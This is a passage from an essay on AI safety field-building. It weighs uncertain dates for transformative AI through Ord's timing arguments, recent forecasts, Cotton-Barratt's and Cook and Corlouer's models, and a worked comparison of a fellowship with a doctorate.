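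If demand is shifting towards such roles, research-led growth has a weakness unrelated to the length of a doctorate. A paper on deception in language models may reach a machine-learning researcher within a day of publication, but it is unlikely to reach an experienced hospital operations manager, who is more likely to join because somebody invites them to an event or offers them a job. Research can still help indirectly by giving journalists, policymakers and the public evidence that the risks are real, and by producing results that a good communicator can explain.

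## How should effort be divided when the date is unknown?

If transformative AI is two years away, the field needs people who can contribute now, but if it is twenty years away, there is time for doctorates, new institutions and several generations of students. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so any career choice or grant will look wrong for some arrival dates.

### Which work is worth doing early?

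In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on such risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, depends on when it is done. One reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Somebody who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway.

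Against this he set four reasons to work early:

- **Course-setting.** A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from turning round the sooner it does so.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree is worth more at the start of a career, because there are more years left in which to use it.
- **Growth.** Recruits go on to recruit others. He thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours later.
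- **Serial depth.** Some stages cannot overlap, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor before the ninth. He was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved only a couple of years.

At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the leading AI researchers among them gave 2050. Ord therefore assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He guessed that over such a long period, research on a specific danger might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He recommended spending a decade mostly on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more of the specialised research in the decades after.

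He made an exception for research that makes the field grow. Early papers might earn the subject "enough academic credibility to attract a wealth of mainstream academic attention", and far more people would then work on it. Mainstream academics have since begun to join the field. Some early research would also show whether the risk was real, and a movement that dealt only in abstractions would struggle to survive. This argument supports research-led growth, but it implies that an early paper matters mainly for the people it attracts, so a paper that no outsider reads would be worth little.

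With only a few years left, the same reasoning leads to nearly the opposite advice, because growth has little time to compound. At 20% a year, an hour put into growth becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, close to the hundred Ord had in mind, but only 2.5 hours after five years and 1.4 after two. A good recruiter can beat that average, but hardly by enough to make up the difference. Self-improvement also has to be quick, since a six-year degree would finish too late if only five years remain.

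Nearsightedness is also less of a problem. AI that transforms the world in 2028 will probably resemble today's models and come from an existing company, so researchers can test safeguards on similar models now. Serial depth becomes more pressing. If a safeguard needs three year-long rounds of research, each building on the last, and three years remain, the first round has to start now, and recruiting more people won't let the rounds overlap. Course-setting keeps some of its value, because a week spent discovering that a project is pointless can still save a year of work.

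### How much do forecasters disagree?

In March 2026, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that most people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates for advanced AI, rather than have short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much that nobody can be confident that everyone who expects a very different date is wrong. Many well-informed people are also very unsure of their own estimates.

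His main example was Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later, so by his estimates someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

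Ord's median date for transformative AI, which he defines partly as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His median was the same in July, when he spoke to Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, although he said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

Forecasts from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, have changed a lot since that essay. The group tracks an "automated coder", AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). His co-authors expected the automated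 coder later and were much less certain about the date.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, cited in March 2026 | AI matching top experts | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
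| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. An automated coder could exist for years before civilisation changed.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, because METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They all now think that in 2027 AI systems will probably become good enough at research that a company would prefer them to the best human team in the world working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

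Other experts remain unconvinced. Later that month, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it overtakes every human expert before 2029. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

Recent experience is some reason to trust the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worst. The main exception was company leaders, who expected slightly too much. But someone can underestimate the next eighteen months of progress and still be right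 that AI will take a long time to transform the world. Kokotajlo's group has also forecast too fast a pace at times, and judged in August that actual progress was at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Anyone planning a career should allow for a possible slowdown, which moves the dates later. Lifland and colleagues themselves want a pause, which would give many slow projects time to finish. After November's evidence, it seems reasonable to put more weight on the next three years than Ord did in March, while keeping a substantial chance that transformative AI arrives after 2035.

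### Which slow projects are still worth starting?

Ord lists kinds of work that can be very valuable but take years: founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research, writing a book, completing a doctorate, rising through a government, and training promising students in AI safety or governance. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably undervalue such projects.

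He illustrated this with a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In general, if AI has a probability $p$ of arriving before a slow project pays off, the project has to be $1/(1-p)$ times as valuable as a quick alternative to be equally worth doing. That multiple is 1.25 if $p$ is 20%, 2 if it is 50% and 5 if it is 80%.

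People's best option is often several times better than their next best, so many slow projects would pass this test. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His own experience offers some support. He hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and the book later helped bring Ryan Kidd of MATS into the field. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But these successes were chosen in hindsight, from a period when transformative AI did not arrive.

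The book calculation also overstates the value of a doctorate. It treats the benefit as arriving all at once, but most of it comes from the years of work that follow. A student who graduates a year before transformative AI finishes in time, but has only a year to use the training.

### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in 2028, but many others will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives in 2045. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) made this point in reply to Ord's 2014 essay. If each additional year of research achieves less than the one before, work is most valuable for the case where AI comes soon, because that case will get the least of it.

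He compared AI arriving within twenty years ($S$, for soon) with AI arriving twenty to seventy years away ($L$, for later). The relative value of a little extra work on each is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The last ratio assumes that every doubling of total work raises the chance of success by the same amount, so one more year of work raises that chance in proportion to $1/r$.

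Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but their estimates imply that extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable.

A second version allowed for growth by assuming that work done now attracts more work later, until the deadline. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The estimates gave $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$, which made work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions. He had eight estimates of the relative probability and only five of each other ratio, and they varied enough to reverse the answer. He concluded only that neither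 kind of work was many times better than the other, and that the field might be neglecting early arrival.

He also suspected that people neglect unlikely early dates for fear of looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who prepares for it will seem to have wasted their time in 99 cases out of 100. Within the AI safety field, people may now fear looking silly for planning around a late date instead. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said that people dread feeling like a "chump" after spending years on a project that AI makes obsolete, but that someone can regret a decision that was right given what they knew.

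Late arrival has advantages that partly offset the case for prioritizing early arrival because it is neglected. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, the field can raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future will be 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very early date carries a greater risk that a few people seize power. If the difference is 50%, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

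Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the possibility that advanced AI arrives soon. Funders should look further ahead, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety within a year or two. Outreach to students is worth much less if automation comes in 2027. Research aimed at an early date also builds a community that can move on to other problems if the date passes.

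### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work*, tried to calculate how fast funders should spend. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for AI safety, starting with $4 billion. Each year the funder buys research, buys influence over how companies develop AI, or saves. They assumed that savings grow by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%, and that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. They also assumed that influence fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

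Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: extra preparation makes little difference when the world is hopelessly unprepared, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is almost certain. The funder chooses a spending schedule that maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\, Q(t)\, e^{-dt}\, dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability density of AGI arriving at time $t$, $Q(t)$ is the chance that it goes well given the preparation by then, and $d$ is a 2% annual discount for other disasters that would make the work irrelevant.

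The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. Two of the hard cases have ranges because the write-up gives more than one figure for them.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

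Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year. The deadline matters most when the problem is hard. A funder with plenty of time can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, while a funder with eight years has to spend quickly or it will never reach it. When AGI was likely to come soon, the calculation only occasionally favoured betting on late arrival.

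These figures are less firm than they look. An earlier model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* never put the best rate above 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4–6%, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The very high rates therefore depend on being fairly sure about both the date and the other inputs. Cook said he had thought about each of the roughly forty inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

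The main model counts trained researchers as part of research, so it cannot show how to divide effort between recruiting and direct work. A second model, in the appendix, comes closer to showing this. In that model, the field has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows if left alone, and the field can use up some of it on direct work that soon loses its value. The best plan used up 5–10% of the stock a year when the median date was 2030, and no more than about 3% when it was 2040 or 2050.

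This looks like strong support for building the field first, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that the stock grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. The second is that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that allowing for an early arrival would mean more direct work at the start. The third is that direct work recruits nobody, which leaves research-led growth out of the calculation. The calculation is also dated, because a median of 2030 was about eight years away when they wrote and is now about four.

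They thought the model's biggest weakness was its lack of outside research, which means the funder has to pay for nearly all progress. This weakness matters more now because people outside the safety organisations write most safety papers.

### A fellowship or a doctorate?

An example shows how an uncertain date affects a newcomer's choice between a training programme and a doctorate. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2, 5 or 15 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Someone who takes the training programme produces half as much as a full researcher from the end of year one, while someone who takes the doctorate produces as much as a full researcher from the end of year six. Only work done before transformative AI arrives counts. The table gives each person's total output in years of a full researcher's work.

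| Arrival | Probability | Programme entrant | Doctoral entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 15 years | 0.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| **Expected output** | | **3.05** | **2.70** |

The programme scores slightly higher. If the last date is 25 years away instead of 15, the outputs in that row become 12 and 19, and the doctorate scores higher, by 5.70 to 4.55. The two are equal when the last date is a little over 17 years away.

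The doctorate has value only if AI arrives late. There is a 70% chance that the doctoral entrant contributes nothing, but the remaining 30% can be enough to make the doctorate the better choice. How far off the late date is can matter more than how likely an early one is. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there is an even chance of arrival within two years, but with a last date of 25 years the doctorate still comes out ahead, 3.80 to 3.25. A median date alone is therefore not enough to make the choice, which depends on how late AI might arrive and how likely that is.

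The example understates the doctorate's output because it ignores research that students do before they graduate. If the student produces a quarter of a full researcher's output from the end of year two, the doctorate's expected output in the original 15-year case rises from 2.70 to 3.30, which is higher than the programme's. Even 15% would make the two roughly equal.

Cotton-Barratt's argument favours the programme over the doctorate. In the 25-year version, the programme overtakes the doctorate again if work that comes in time for an early arrival is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as work that helps only with a late one. That is easy to believe, because a field of constant size would do five times as much work in 25 years as in five, and on his assumption about diminishing returns, an extra year of work would be worth about five times as much in the five-year case. Automation also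 weakens the case for the doctorate, since AI systems may be doing most research well before the late date.

The choice also need not be permanent. Suppose the programme entrant works for five years, then starts a doctorate if transformative AI has not arrived. In the 25-year scenario, they produce 2 years' worth of research before the doctorate and 14 after it. The expected output is 5.75 years' worth, marginally better than starting the doctorate immediately and much better than never doing one. The example makes this look easier than it is, because anyone who reaches year five knows that twenty more years remain, whereas in reality they would still be guessing. Some would also find it hard to go back to a student's income. But a few years of experience might shorten the doctorate or improve the choice of subject.

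### One career and a whole field

The same figures have different implications for one person and for the field. The field loses little if one doctoral student graduates too late. But transformative AI arrives on the same date for everyone, so if all newcomers took doctorates, they could all graduate too late. The table shows the years of research from 100 newcomers in the version with a last date of 25 years.

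| Choice of 100 newcomers | AI in 2 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 25 years | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All enter programmes | 50 | 200 | 1,200 | 455 |
| Half choose each | 25 | 100 | 1,550 | 512.5 |
| All take doctorates | 0 | 0 | 1,900 | 570 |

Sending everyone to do a doctorate gives the highest expected output, but also a 70% chance of getting nothing. An even split reduces expected output by about 10%, but the field gets some new research whenever advanced AI arrives. That is worth the loss if the first hundred researcher-years on an urgent problem matter more than the fifteenth hundred.

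The field can divide its effort between early and late dates without each person dividing their time. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival, rather than one strategy for both. Ord similarly said in his interview with Wiblin that somebody should be working on each plausible date, but individuals can specialise. In his view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a position of influence over a decade should not give it up because AI might come first. He compared the problem to running a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town should make an evacuation plan now and also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

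People also differ in their skills and opportunities, so a split sacrifices less than the table suggests. An engineer with an offer from a safety team would lose a lot by starting a doctorate. A student who enjoys slow theoretical problems and has found a sympathetic professor might be mediocre at the quick experiments that fellowships reward. Doctoral students also take little time from the mentors whom fellowships are short of, because university professors supervise most doctorates.

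A newcomer's best choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. If nearly everyone in the field is preparing for 2028, one more person may achieve more by preparing for 2038. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety already hedge heavily against early arrival and may even be betting on it, while governments do far too little to prepare for it. He is unsure because it is hard to know what the whole field is working on. Students choosing between a fellowship and a doctorate know even less, so he wants funders, career advisers and movement builders to track the overall balance.
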